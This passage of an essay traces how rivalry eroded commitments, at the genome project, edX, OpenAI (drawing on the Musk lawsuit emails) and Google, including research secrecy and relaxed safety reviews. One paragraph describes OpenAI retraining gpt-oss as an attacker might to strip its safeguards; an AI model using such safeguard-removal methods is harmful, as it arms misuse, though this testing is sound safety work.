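The Human Genome Project began in 1990 as a publicly funded effort to read the three billion letters of human DNA by 2005. In May 1998, when the project had finished only a few per cent of the sequence, the biologist Craig Venter and the instrument maker Perkin-Elmer announced a company that would sequence the genome by 2001. The company, soon named Celera, planned to sell access to its data. Venter suggested that the public project sequence the mouse instead.

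The leaders of the public project had reason to take Celera's schedule seriously, because the company would have hundreds of new automated sequencing machines. If Celera finished first, Congress might stop paying for the public effort, and scientists would then depend on a company for basic information about human biology.

In October 1998 the American agencies responded by moving the date for a complete sequence from 2005 to the end of 2003 and adding an intermediate goal, a "working draft" of at least 90 per cent of the genome by the end of 2001. In March 1999 they moved the draft's date forward to the spring of 2000.

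A draft was faster to produce because the laboratories read each stretch of DNA fewer times and put off the slow work of closing gaps. The version they published in February 2001 lacked about a tenth of the part of the genome that contains most genes. It had roughly 150,000 gaps, and the order of the pieces was uncertain in many places. Some scientists feared that nobody would pay to finish the sequence once a draft existed. The project continued, however, and announced a finished sequence in April 2003. The version it described the following year had 341 gaps and still lacked some highly repetitive regions, which other researchers completed in 2022.

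The project kept its commitment to openness throughout, even though this helped its competitor, Celera. At a meeting in Bermuda in 1996, the leaders of the main sequencing laboratories had agreed to put every assembled stretch of more than a thousand letters into a public database, preferably within 24 hours. Celera could download the public data each day and used them in its own assembly of the genome, while making its own data available only under its terms of access.

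The rule survived partly because no single laboratory could change it. The work involved centres in six countries, and their main funders, the US government and the Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity, expected them to follow the rule. The funders also paid to speed up the work. Within days of Venter's announcement, the Wellcome Trust roughly doubled its support for the Sanger Centre, the largest British laboratory in the project, so the centre could keep up without selling access to its data.

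Openness was also the public laboratories' reason for staying in the race, so locking up their data to beat Celera would have defeated their purpose. Merger talks between the two sides collapsed in early 2000, largely over how long Celera could restrict the use of the combined data. In June 2000 the two sides announced their drafts together at the White House.

### The sale of edX

Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) founded edX in 2012 and each promised it $30 million. It offered university courses online, many of them free. Its main competitor, Coursera, was a venture-backed company that two Stanford professors founded the same year. The founders of edX presented its nonprofit status as a reason for other universities and their professors to trust it with their courses.

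In June 2021 Harvard and MIT agreed to sell edX for a reported $800 million to 2U, a company that ran online degree programmes for universities for a share of the tuition. The universities argued that the pandemic had greatly increased demand for online teaching and that commercial platforms were investing more than a nonprofit could. Coursera had raised about half a billion dollars by selling shares that March, so the universities were right that edX had a better-funded rival.

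Some professors objected that they had made their courses for a nonprofit, often with little or no extra pay, and that the universities were now selling the result to a company that answered to shareholders. They also distrusted 2U's business, which critics blamed for keeping the price of online degrees high. The founders could have put more money into edX, since Harvard's endowment alone exceeded $40 billion, or they could have asked the many other universities that used it to share the cost.

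The universities had strong evidence for only the first of the five steps from a close rival to a broken commitment. Coursera's wealth threatened edX's market share more than its mission of giving people access to good courses, since Coursera also let people follow many courses without paying. The universities' best reply was that a platform that fell far behind would lose its learners and partner universities, and would serve nobody. They did not show that this was about to happen, though it might have eventually.

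Harvard and MIT did obtain some protection for the mission. 2U promised to run edX as a public benefit company and to keep a free option for taking courses. The proceeds went to a nonprofit that the two universities control, now called Axim Collaborative, which supports wider access to education. The nonprofit also kept responsibility for Open edX, the platform's open-source software, which anyone can still use to run courses.

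2U was supposed to provide the capital edX lacked, but it had borrowed heavily to pay for the purchase and ran short of money within three years. In July 2024 it filed for bankruptcy under a plan already agreed with its main lenders, and two months later it emerged as a private company with less than half its former debt. The courses stayed online throughout. The bankruptcy did not affect the money from the sale, because the universities had taken cash rather than shares, but it left edX under the control of 2U's former lenders, whom no university had chosen.

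### What kept commitments in place

The NIH guidelines and the genome project's rule on data were both in writing and both covered many laboratories, but only the genome project's rule held when pressure was greatest. One difference was how quickly a breach would be discovered. If a sequencing centre had stopped releasing data, its partners would soon have noticed, because they used the same public database. At UCSF the evidence was in private notebooks. The use of the plasmid was revealed only through a rumour and a reporter, and the source of the published data emerged only in a lawsuit eighteen years later.

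Funders also helped preserve commitments, but only when they wanted them kept. The Wellcome Trust funded both speed and openness. The NIH funded the insulin research and wrote the rules, but its deputy director helped keep the handling of a violation informal, while the companies courting Goodman offered money for the clone itself. No outside funder could insist that edX remain a nonprofit, and the two universities that owned it could sell it once they agreed.

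Keeping the commitment would have delayed UCSF by about three months, whereas Harvard and MIT faced expenses with no obvious end. That makes their decision easier to understand, but it also made it more important to establish how much money edX needed, and for how long, before they gave up control of it.

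## 2015–2019: OpenAI, Google and the end of the pure nonprofit

OpenAI's founders chose a nonprofit in 2015 partly because they feared what Google would do with powerful AI. By 2019 they had decided that a nonprofit could not keep up with Google, and they set up a company that could pay investors. Elon Musk, a co-founder who also runs Tesla and SpaceX, left OpenAI's board in 2018 and later sued the organisation. The lawsuit made many of the founders' emails public, and *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* compiles them by date. OpenAI chose some of the emails to release in its own defence, so the collection is not a neutral sample.

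### A nonprofit to beat Google

On 25 May 2015 Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Musk that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, and that it would therefore be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a nonprofit, so that the technology would belong to the world.

Google had bought DeepMind, a leading AI laboratory in London, the year before. Altman gave no evidence that Google was close to a breakthrough, and his argument required only that AI was inevitable and that Google was the wrong owner. But he did think Google was well ahead, and he testified that he almost didn't start OpenAI because catching up seemed hopeless, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026).

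At this stage, fear of a rival led to a commitment. The announcement that Altman and Musk drafted that December described a nonprofit "unencumbered by an obligation to generate financial returns". Musk had suggested an ordinary company with a nonprofit beside it, but he accepted Altman's plan. He also wanted to announce $1 billion in funding because he thought $100 million would look hopeless next to what Google and Facebook were spending. He promised to provide whatever other donors did not.

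In February 2016 Musk estimated, based on DeepMind's resources, that its chance of creating "a deep mind", presumably human-level AI, would probably pass 10 per cent within two to three years, though perhaps not 50 per cent. Ilya Sutskever, a leading researcher whom OpenAI had hired from Google, replied the same morning that nobody could build such a system yet because key ideas were missing. He wrote that large computer clusters helped but mattered less than good people.

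DeepMind had built nothing of the kind by February 2019, but this does not show that Musk was wrong, since an event with a 10 per cent chance usually does not happen. His email also said that it is "far better to overestimate than underestimate competitors", a rule the US Air Force could have used to defend its missile estimates. For hiring, which Musk wanted to speed up, following the rule costs little more than some high salaries. It is a poor guide to whether an organisation should give up a commitment, because every error it produces favours giving the commitment up.

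### The price of keeping up

In June 2017 Sutskever reported that large computing clusters had become far more important. Google's clusters had once let it run many experiments at once but could not speed up a single large one, so a small laboratory could compete. Researchers had since learned to run one experiment on hundreds of graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most of the computation in AI training. He said a laboratory now needed a cluster 10 to 100 times larger than before to compete.

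A month later he estimated that Google Brain, the company's other main AI group, had about 100,000 GPUs. OpenAI had 600. He wanted 5,000 as soon as possible, which would cost at most $12 million to buy and $5–6 million to run over the next year. He thought artificial general intelligence (AGI) would eventually take up to $10 billion of hardware.

This is the best evidence in the emails for changing OpenAI's structure, because it explains why money had started to matter more. It also separates two needs: a rich donor could pay for 5,000 GPUs, and Musk told his colleagues to do what they needed to do, but donors were much less likely to provide $10 billion. How soon OpenAI would need that sum depended on Sutskever's timetable, which was too optimistic in places. He expected that within three years robotics would be "completely solved" and AI would consistently win programming competitions,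 but neither had happened by July 2020.

On 13 July, Greg Brockman, another founder, reported after a meeting that Musk thought a nonprofit might no longer be the right structure. Brockman and Sutskever agreed. A week later, their regular update to Musk listed "Designing the for-profit structure" among the next tasks.

The following day, 21 July, Musk forwarded a *New York Times* story about China's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. He wrote that the Chinese would do whatever it took to obtain OpenAI's work, and that this was "maybe another reason to change course". Brockman agreed completely. He proposed that OpenAI remain a nonprofit until the end of 2017, start a for-profit company for research and hardware in 2018, and turn the work into a government project at an unspecified date.

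The dates show that the founders were already designing a for-profit, so the story did not prompt that plan. Musk was worried that China would take what OpenAI developed, and he didn't claim that China was close. Better security would have addressed that worry more directly than a for-profit structure, which has no obvious advantage over a nonprofit in protecting secrets.

### Who would control the new company

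On 11 August OpenAI's software beat top players at a one-on-one version of the video game Dota 2. Musk called this "the triggering event" for the next step, and the founders spent six weeks negotiating over the new company.

Google's computing power could explain why the founders wanted investors, but not why one founder should own most of the shares. Musk wanted a majority stake, the role of chief executive and the right to appoint four directors, so that he would "unequivocally have initial control". He expected his influence to shrink to about a quarter as the board grew. According to OpenAI (2024), he said he needed $80 billion for a city on Mars. Musk later defended his terms in court by comparing them with his stake in Tesla, which had fallen from a majority to about 15 per cent (PBS's *Elon Musk tells his side of OpenAI's beginnings*). Altman told the same court that Musk had at one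 point wanted 90 per cent of OpenAI (Arab News' *Musk ‘wanted 90 percent’ of OpenAI, Altman tells feisty tech titan trial*).

In mid-September Musk had an aide register a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. Five days later Sutskever and Brockman wrote to Musk and Altman that they had made a mistake. They said Musk's terms gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI", although OpenAI existed to prevent an AGI dictatorship and Musk himself feared that Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, would create one. They also asked Altman why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him, and admitted that the prospect of financial returns had influenced their own decisions.

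Musk ended the talks nine minutes later. He wrote that he would give no more money until they committed to stay, because otherwise he was "essentially providing free funding for you to create a startup".

The emails contain little evidence that Hassabis would have done worse with AGI than anyone else. Musk complained of DeepMind's "one mind to rule the world philosophy" without explaining it. Hassabis had written to Musk in January 2016 to warn that releasing AI openly might be dangerous (Internal Tech Emails, 2026). His warning prompted Sutskever to explain when OpenAI should become less open. Sutskever and Brockman's objection to Musk's terms was better reasoned than Musk's complaint about DeepMind, because it applied to anyone with sole control of AGI, including Musk, their largest donor.

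After the talks collapsed, all the founders returned to the nonprofit for the time being. Altman thought he could raise tens of millions of dollars in donations, while Brockman and Sutskever thought hundreds of millions were possible. One funder, whom the emails call Holden, had hinted that he might give more if OpenAI stayed a nonprofit, and Altman mentioned $100 million. Google still had as many GPUs, but the founders evidently did not think its lead required them to accept whatever terms would bring in money fastest.

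The dispute is some evidence that neither Musk nor his colleagues cared only about beating Google, since either side could have given way on control. His colleagues had a principled reason to refuse him control, because they thought it would defeat the mission. Musk could make a similar argument if he trusted himself with AGI more than he trusted them, but people outside the negotiation had little reason to accept it.

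### "Certain failure relative to Google"

According to OpenAI's account in *The truth Elon left out* (2026), Musk agreed in mid-January 2018 that OpenAI should raise $10 billion through an initial coin offering, the sale of a new cryptocurrency. He told his colleagues that they had solved their long-term funding problem.

On 31 January he wrote that OpenAI was "on a path of certain failure relative to Google" and that he would not support the coin offering. Google's lead can hardly have changed much in two weeks, but the plan for raising money had changed, and the other founders had also come to doubt it.

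Forty-two minutes earlier, Musk had received a chart from Andrej Karpathy, an OpenAI researcher he had recruited to Tesla. It showed how many papers each institution had submitted to ICLR, a leading AI conference, including papers the conference had rejected. Google had 83, while the top universities had 20 to 30 each. Karpathy called this "an imperfect measure", since some companies care less than others about publishing.

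Brockman replied that evening that OpenAI did not encourage its researchers to write papers, so counting papers was a poor way to measure its work. He preferred to count major demonstrations of working systems over the previous five years. He could think of two, one from each lab: DeepMind's AlphaZero, which taught itself to play Go and chess, and OpenAI's Dota player.

He was right about the papers, but he had picked a measure that favored OpenAI. He also named eight other breakthroughs that researchers admired. None came from OpenAI, although people who had since joined it were responsible for three.

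Karpathy made a stronger case to Musk an hour later. DeepMind had spent about $250 million in 2016, not counting computing, and might now be spending half a billion a year. Its parent company, Alphabet, had made about $20 billion in profit and could easily afford this. Karpathy suspected that computing power was necessary for AGI and might even be sufficient. Google could copy any idea OpenAI published and run it on far more machines, so OpenAI might be helping Google "for free" by publishing.

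The founders were thus comparing the two sides in at least four ways:

| Measure | Google and DeepMind | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs, mid-2017 | about 100,000 at Google Brain (OpenAI's estimate) | 600 |
| Yearly spending | about $250 million at DeepMind in 2016, without computing | at most $150 million needed for 2018 |
| Papers submitted to the conference | 83 | not given in Karpathy's email |
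| Major demonstrations, by Brockman's count | 1 | 1 |

If computing power drives progress, as Karpathy argued and later events largely supported, budgets and chips are better evidence than papers. But they show a laboratory's capacity rather than its progress, and nobody in these emails estimated the gap in months or years.

Karpathy wanted OpenAI to "attach to Tesla as its cash cow" rather than become an ordinary for-profit company. He thought that developing a product would distract the researchers and that investors might push them in the wrong direction. Karpathy worked for Tesla and Musk ran it, so both had an interest in this conclusion. Musk forwarded Karpathy's email to Brockman and Sutskever and wrote that Karpathy was "exactly right". He added that even with Tesla's help, OpenAI had only a small chance of becoming a counterweight to Google.

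Brockman agreed that OpenAI had to change course, but wanted it to expand and to "try our best to remain a non-profit". Altman was already working on a way to take investors' money. All of them accepted that Google was far ahead. This gave them a reason to find more money but did not settle which structure OpenAI should adopt, and each of them drew a different conclusion.

OpenAI's researchers did not want to work at Tesla, and Musk left the board in February 2018.

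### Returns of up to 100 times

By March 2018, a month before OpenAI published its Charter of principles, Altman was considering an investment structure that capped returns at 50 times the money invested. A year later, he had settled the details. OpenAI moved most of its staff into a new company, OpenAI LP, which could sell stakes to investors and give them to employees, while the original nonprofit kept control of the company.

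OpenAI capped the first investors' returns at 100 times their investment and expected to set lower caps in later rounds. Someone who invested $10 million could receive at most $1 billion, and anything the stake earned beyond that would go to the nonprofit. The cap would therefore limit investors' returns only if OpenAI became one of the most profitable investments in history, which its founders thought was possible.

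Other rules protected the mission more directly. Investors and employees had to sign an agreement that OpenAI's duty to its Charter came before their profits. Only a minority of the nonprofit's directors could hold stakes in the company, and only directors without stakes could vote when investors' interests might conflict with the mission. This structure departed much less from the original commitment than Musk's 2017 proposal did, because buying shares did not give anyone control.

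Altman sent Musk a draft of the announcement on 6 March 2019. According to the draft, spending on computing was growing exponentially across the field, and OpenAI would need "many billions of dollars", more than it had been able to raise as a nonprofit. Although the founders had discussed Google in private for almost four years, the draft did not mention Google or any other competitor, so readers had no specific claim about a rival to check.

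OpenAI did have a shortage of donations. Altman testified at the trial that he and Brockman had raised only about $50 million from charitable donors and that Musk had cut off gifts of $5 million a quarter, The Mendocino Voice reported. Musk had given about $38 million in all, according to OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026). In 2015 OpenAI had described his commitment as up to $1 billion, and its lawyer questioned him about the difference, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI*. Part of the shortage therefore came from the quarrel over control. But even $1 billion would have covered only a tenth of what the founders expected to need.

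The founders had less evidence that they needed the money immediately. Brockman wrote in November 2017 that "right now more dollars wouldn't make us move faster". In December 2018 Altman told Musk that OpenAI should have enough money for about two years, even if it grew aggressively. It makes sense to raise money before it runs out, particularly for a laboratory that has to order hardware in advance, but the board that approved the new company was acting on a forecast and had time to consider the terms.

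### What the trial revealed about motives

Musk's case reached a jury in Oakland in April and May 2026. According to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026), Altman testified that a for-profit structure was the only way to raise enough money to develop safe and powerful AI. Musk accused his former colleagues of stealing a charity to enrich themselves. The jury found that he had sued too late, so its verdict did not settle who was right about motives.

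The most revealing exhibit was Brockman's private journal. On 6 November 2017 he wrote that he and Sutskever "truly want the b-corp", meaning a for-profit company with a social purpose. In his view, they could not tell Musk they were committed to the nonprofit, because "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie". He also wrote that "the true answer is that we want him out".

OpenAI has published longer extracts, which make these lines look better. Musk was asking the two men to commit to the nonprofit on terms that included more board seats for him, and Brockman was explaining why it would be dishonest to accept. A well-funded nonprofit was second on their list of options. Brockman thought it would be "morally bankrupt" to convert the nonprofit without Musk, which is hard to reconcile with what OpenAI did sixteen months later, although Musk had by then left of his own accord.

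In another entry from that year, Brockman asked himself, "What will take me to $1B?" *'What Will Take Me To $1B?'* (Atkins, 2026) reports that he wrote this days after telling Musk that OpenAI would remain a nonprofit. An undated note among the exhibits combines ambition with fear of Google. Its writer mentions "race dynamics" with Hassabis and Google Brain and adds that "being the Kings of AI is not so bad". PC Gamer's *Elon Musk, Sam Altman and the world's billionaires are terrified* attributes the note to Altman, but it reads like part of Brockman's journal.

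Musk's motives were mixed too. According to The Mendocino Voice, Sutskever testified that Musk had not objected to a for-profit structure but had insisted on control and most of the economic interest. So both sides wanted a for-profit company in 2017 and disagreed mainly about who would run it.

The fear of Google was also real. In February 2018 Shivon Zilis, Musk's liaison with OpenAI, told him that a good future was very unlikely "if someone doesn't slow Demis down". She was writing privately, with no investors or public to impress. Brockman and Sutskever could have feared DeepMind while also wanting to be rich and finding Musk impossible to work with. The exhibits make it hard to believe that fear of Google was the only reason for the change, or that it was just a pretext.

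### "0%. Not 1%"

On 26 December 2018 Musk sent his bleakest forecast, in which he put the probability of OpenAI being relevant compared with DeepMind and Google at "0%. Not 1%" unless there was "a dramatic change in execution and resources". He said several hundred million dollars would not be enough, because OpenAI needed "billions per year immediately". PC Gamer found that he had linked to an article about AlphaZero.

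OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and Google had to catch up. Musk's forecast had applied only if nothing dramatic changed, and OpenAI's resources did change, so this outcome does not show that he was wrong. Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019 and $13 billion in total, according to Engadget's *Microsoft’s OpenAI partnership was born from Google envy*. Fear of Google also helped motivate that investment. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, had warned his superiors that the company was "multiple years behind the competition" in the scale of its machine learning.

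A conditional forecast like Musk's is very hard to refute. He would have been clearly wrong only if OpenAI had stayed as it was and flourished, which nobody can observe now because OpenAI changed. Its success after changing is consistent with what he wrote, and if it had failed, he could have replied that the change was too small. Other forecasts of this kind share the problem, because people who say that a rival will win unless the organisation changes are usually trying to bring about that change.

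Indirect evidence favours Musk's view that OpenAI needed far more money. The companies now at the frontier all got there with billions of dollars from investors or, in Google's case, from a profitable parent, rather than with donations. A small nonprofit would therefore probably have fallen behind, though this evidence does not justify putting its chance of keeping up at exactly zero.

Other parts of the forecast are easier to check and were less accurate. OpenAI did not receive billions a year immediately. Most of Microsoft's money came in 2023, after ChatGPT had made OpenAI the leader, so a smaller and slower change was enough. Musk also seems to have misjudged where OpenAI stood. According to Fortune (2024), Scott wrote in the June 2019 email, before Microsoft invested, that he was impressed by the infrastructure both Google and OpenAI had built, and that he began to take the field seriously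 after seeing language models that Microsoft could not easily copy.

Nine days before the "0%" email, Altman had told Musk that OpenAI was making fast progress on language and hoped to have "a good dialogue bot" the next year. The bot took several years longer than that, but language models eventually put OpenAI ahead. Musk focused instead on AlphaZero, DeepMind's board-game system, whose success turned out to be a poor guide to who would lead.

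The lead did not stay with one company either. Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* (2026) reported that Google's Gemini model pushed OpenAI into a "code red" effort to keep up at the end of 2025. Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026) reported that by August 2026 Google was struggling to keep pace with OpenAI and Anthropic, and Hassabis was giving up day-to-day control of DeepMind. In January 2018, before Anthropic existed, Musk had warned that everyone except Google would become irrelevant without dramatic action.

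In October 2020, more than a year after Microsoft first invested in OpenAI, Altman wrote that there was "no way we can hold a candle to DeepMind without many billions of dollars". The capped-profit company had already raised its first billion dollars, and he was using the same argument to ask for more.

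## 2016–2025: withheld research, shorter testing and Google's weapons pledge

When OpenAI's founders introduced the laboratory as a nonprofit in December 2015, they said they would encourage its researchers to publish and would share any patents with the world, but three weeks later they were discussing when to share less.

On 2 January 2016 Musk passed on Hassabis's warning that releasing AI openly might be dangerous. Sutskever replied within the hour, in an email reproduced in full in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. He argued that if AI suddenly improved very fast and an unsafe system was easier to build than a safe one, published research would help "someone unscrupulous with access to overwhelming amount of hardware". He concluded that as OpenAI came closer to building AI, "it will make sense to start being less open". He took the "Open" in the company's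 name to mean that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and thought it "totally OK to not share the science". He still favoured sharing everything for the time being, "for recruitment purposes", and Musk answered the email with "Yup".

In March a fact checker from *Wired* asked whether OpenAI was giving away all its research. Brockman drafted a reply that OpenAI was doing so in the short term but might later hold back "a potentially dangerous technology", and Musk approved it. The draft did not mention recruitment.

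The founders therefore had a competitive reason to be open at first and a safety reason to become secretive later. But competition could easily become a reason for secrecy too, because once a laboratory is famous enough to attract researchers without publishing, openness mainly helps its rivals, as Karpathy told Musk in 2018.

### Danger and advantage

Companies often cite both danger and competition as reasons for secrecy, but the two call for different behaviour. A lab that fears misuse wants to keep a dangerous tool from people who would do harm with it. It can share the tool with researchers it trusts, and has little reason to keep hiding it once the same thing is freely available elsewhere. If a lab fears losing its lead, it wants to keep its methods from other labs, including careful ones, but it can sell the finished product to almost anybody. For Szilard, who tried to keep fission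 research from Germany, the two reasons called for the same behaviour because Germany was both the rival and the danger.

OpenAI's April 2018 Charter mentioned only one of them, predicting that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future".

The company first acted on that prediction in February 2019, with GPT-2, a language model that could write several coherent paragraphs on almost any subject. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) announced that the company would withhold the full model and release a much smaller version, because people might use the full one to produce fake news, impersonate others online or automate spam. The company called this an experiment and acknowledged that it was not sure the decision was right and that some other researchers could reproduce the work.

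OpenAI then released larger versions in stages. A model's size is measured by its number of parameters, or weights, which are the values it learns in training. Anyone who has the weights can run and modify the model. The version released in February had 124 million parameters, followed by 355 million in May, 774 million in August and the full 1.5 billion in November. During those nine months, OpenAI gave four universities and research centres access to the larger models to study misuse, bias and ways of detecting machine-written text.

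The research gave OpenAI some grounds for releasing the full model. A Cornell team asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's writing out of 10. The full model scored 6.91 and the next largest 6.72, so releasing it seemed to add little danger. But another team showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage et al., 2019) reported that OpenAI had watched online forums and found some talk of misuse but very little sign that anyone was attempting it. It warned that governments and skilled criminals would be much harder to observe.

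Competitors also influenced the timing, pushing OpenAI towards release. Students at two universities had replicated GPT-2 by then, and one group published its version. Solaiman and colleagues concluded that withholding the model could no longer stop a determined person. This is an argument from *marginal risk*, the risk an organisation adds to what others already cause. By November other organisations had released larger models, and OpenAI said it was finishing the staged release mainly to give the field a complete example to learn from.

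Fear of misuse is a good explanation for why OpenAI initially withheld GPT-2. OpenAI said what it feared, gave outsiders a chance to test those fears, and released the model when the evidence was reassuring. A commercial motive seems less likely, even though OpenAI announced GPT-2 only a month before it set up a company for investors. A company protecting a valuable product would hardly have given it away nine months after announcing it.

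### What OpenAI withheld about GPT-4

OpenAI sold access to its next model, GPT-3, in 2020, but still published the model's size and design. In March 2023, its *GPT-4 Technical Report* omitted the new model's size, design, hardware, training data and training method, "given both the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of such models. The computer scientist Ben Schmidt joked that OpenAI could no longer be called open.

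Sutskever soon said that OpenAI was being secretive primarily because "it is simply a competitive environment", according to Kahn (2023), *With GPT-4, OpenAI's chief scientist says the company has 'a recipe'*. He said safety would become a reason later, when models were more capable. In a talk at Stanford the following month, he said that open-sourcing powerful future models would be irresponsible but that current capabilities were not that high (Stanford eCorner, *Open-Source vs. Closed-Source AI*, 2023).

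He also told The Verge, in an interview that downes.ca reproduces, that OpenAI had been wrong to share its research openly. He had already described openness as a temporary strategy in 2016, although his remark to The Verge makes the move away from openness sound like a lesson from experience.

Competition also explains what OpenAI withheld about GPT-4 better than safety does. A spammer could buy access to the model for a monthly fee without knowing how many parameters it has. The withheld details would mainly help organisations rich enough to train a similar model. Some of those might be dangerous, as Sutskever had feared in 2016, but most were commercial rivals.

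A safety researcher could still argue that the omission protected the public as well as OpenAI's lead, because helping rivals catch up might be unsafe. In the report, OpenAI used the term "acceleration risk" for the danger that a race could lower safety standards and bring powerful AI sooner. If the details of GPT-4 had let five more companies build such a model within months, each would have had less time for testing.

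OpenAI's own evidence complicates this defence. It had asked forecasters with good records in prediction contests how different ways of launching GPT-4 would affect acceleration. They predicted that waiting another six months or launching more quietly would reduce it. OpenAI had already spent six months on safety research and improvements, and it launched without the further delay. Its analysts also expected GPT-4's main international effect to be greater demand for competing products in other countries. The launch was therefore likely to encourage rivals, whatever the report left out. A company chiefly worried about acceleration would have given more weight to the forecast about a delay, although one forecasting exercise is limited evidence and OpenAI called its methods experimental.

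OpenAI promised to share more technical details with outside parties who could advise it on how to weigh secrecy against scientific value. That was a reasonable compromise, because an auditor can check a safety claim without passing the design to a competitor.

In late 2026 OpenAI still keeps the weights of its best models private, but it publishes a good deal about their dangers. *Path to Astra*, for example, explains why the company believes its GPT-6 Astra model can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected computer systems without a person guiding each step. Such information is useful to governments and the public and gives competitors little help in training a model.

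### DeepMind's embargo

Google's researchers had more reason than most to worry that publishing their work would help competitors. In 2017 they published the Transformer, the design on which OpenAI built its GPT ("generative pre-trained Transformer") models.

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder to publish research. Its sources were seven current and former research scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). They described stricter vetting, more bureaucracy and a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. One of them could not imagine the company releasing the Transformer paper now, according to Mora's *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models*. DeepMind replied that it remained committed to publishing research and was updating its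 policies to preserve its teams' ability to contribute.

A six-month embargo is a modest restriction if it works as described. It protects a new method for about as long as the method is likely to give an advantage, then lets everyone learn from it. If Google's openness helped create its strongest competitor, the policy is hardly irrational.

Other decisions that the scientists described are harder to defend. According to Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*, the company held back work that showed Google's own models performing poorly, and also work that exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's. Neither kind of paper would help a rival build a better model, as the Transformer paper did. The first would embarrass Google and the second might start a quarrel with OpenAI, but customers and safety researchers would benefit from both. If the scientists are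 right, the company applied a policy it could justify by competition to results that were merely inconvenient. Accounts from seven people in a laboratory of thousands are not enough to establish how often this happened, and those who had lost arguments over their papers may have been more likely to talk.

Sutskever had valued openness as a way to recruit, and DeepMind has since had trouble keeping researchers. Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, cites an analysis by the data company Zeki. In Europe, the Middle East and Africa, DeepMind's share of research and advanced-engineering hires at the companies Zeki follows fell from 49 per cent in 2022–23 to 18.6 per cent in 2025–26. In the second quarter of 2023, DeepMind hired about twelve such people worldwide for each one who left; by the third quarter of 2026, it hired about two. Zeki's analysts think the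 publication rules may have weakened one of DeepMind's main attractions.

The rules are unlikely to be the main reason people left DeepMind. Of those who left in the year to August 2026, a quarter went to Anthropic and 14 per cent to OpenAI, neither of which publishes its most valuable methods. A researcher who mainly wanted to publish would not have chosen OpenAI. Staff told Nolan about higher pay elsewhere, shares in companies that were about to go public, and frustration with Google's position in the race. Some had joined to do open-ended science and ended up building products, and secrecy was part of that change. Nolan mentions no relaxation of the rules by August 2026.

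### When competition led to openness

The Next Web named DeepSeek, a Chinese company, among the competitors putting pressure on DeepMind when DeepMind tightened its rules. That same year, DeepSeek helped push OpenAI in the opposite direction.

In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model that worked through problems step by step at a much lower cost than its American rivals, and published its weights. Other Chinese companies, including Alibaba and Moonshot, also released open models. Altman soon conceded that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about opening its models to developers. In August OpenAI released the two gpt-oss models, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2.

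In *Open weights and AI for all* (2025), OpenAI explained its reasons in national terms, arguing that the country with the most widely adopted models shapes the standards that others follow. It described models as "a form of soft power" and wanted other countries to build on "US-led rails". The argument depends on developers staying with the tools they already use. Once they have built a product around one company's model, they are likely to use the same tools for the next, so a company that offers no free models may lose them to one that does. Publishing can therefore hurt a rival when companies compete for users, even though it helps the rival when they compete over secret methods.

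OpenAI also gave up little with the release. *OpenAI launches its first open model in years* (Goldman, 2025) quotes a former DeepMind researcher who said such releases are useful to the public while removing "any risk to their core business". OpenAI kept its training data and most valuable methods secret and its best models closed. It declined to compare gpt-oss with DeepSeek's or Alibaba's models, leaving this to others, although competition from those models was plainly one reason for the release.

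OpenAI took the danger of misuse seriously. Released weights cannot be recalled, and people can retrain an open model to remove its safeguards. The company therefore retrained the larger model on biology and cybersecurity data, as an attacker might, and found that it still did not reach the level OpenAI's safety policy classed as "high". Three groups of outside experts reviewed the method, according to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025). This was a better test than any the company had run for the much weaker GPT-2, because it measured what a capable attacker could achieve, while testers in 2019 had mostly watched for signs of attempted misuse.

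The three releases compare as follows:

| Model | Weights | Design and training | Main reasons OpenAI gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (2019) | public after nine months | largely public | misuse, for the delay |
| GPT-4 (2023) | private | secret | competition and safety, for the secrecy |
| gpt-oss (2025) | public at once | design mostly public, training data and key methods secret | wider access and American leadership, for the openness |

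A company can evidently have reason to publish its work or to withhold it when a competitor is close, depending on what it is competing for. OpenAI has not made openness its general practice since. The releases it listed from 22 September to 4 November 2026 were all commercial products, such as GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra.

### "Code red"

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and within weeks Google's management declared a "code red". The company feared for its search business (Fortune, 2026). In January 2023 the New York Times reported, citing an internal presentation, that Google intended to "recalibrate" the level of risk it would accept when releasing AI and to speed up the reviews that checked products for harm. Google said it was still testing its AI internally to make sure it was helpful and safe.

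Google's managers were right that they had a serious competitor. ChatGPT was visibly attracting users faster than almost any product before it. But Google already had capable language models that it had chosen not to release widely, so it was behind in products more than in research. ChatGPT threatened Google's advertising revenue, but it gave Google no new evidence that its own models were safer than its reviewers had thought.

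OpenAI declared its own code red in late 2025, and by August 2026 Google was behind again. Each company had reason to fear losing its lead when it declared the emergency, but neither lost its place in the industry. A company that relaxes a safety review whenever it falls behind will therefore do so often, and needs to decide in advance when the review will return to normal.

### From months to days

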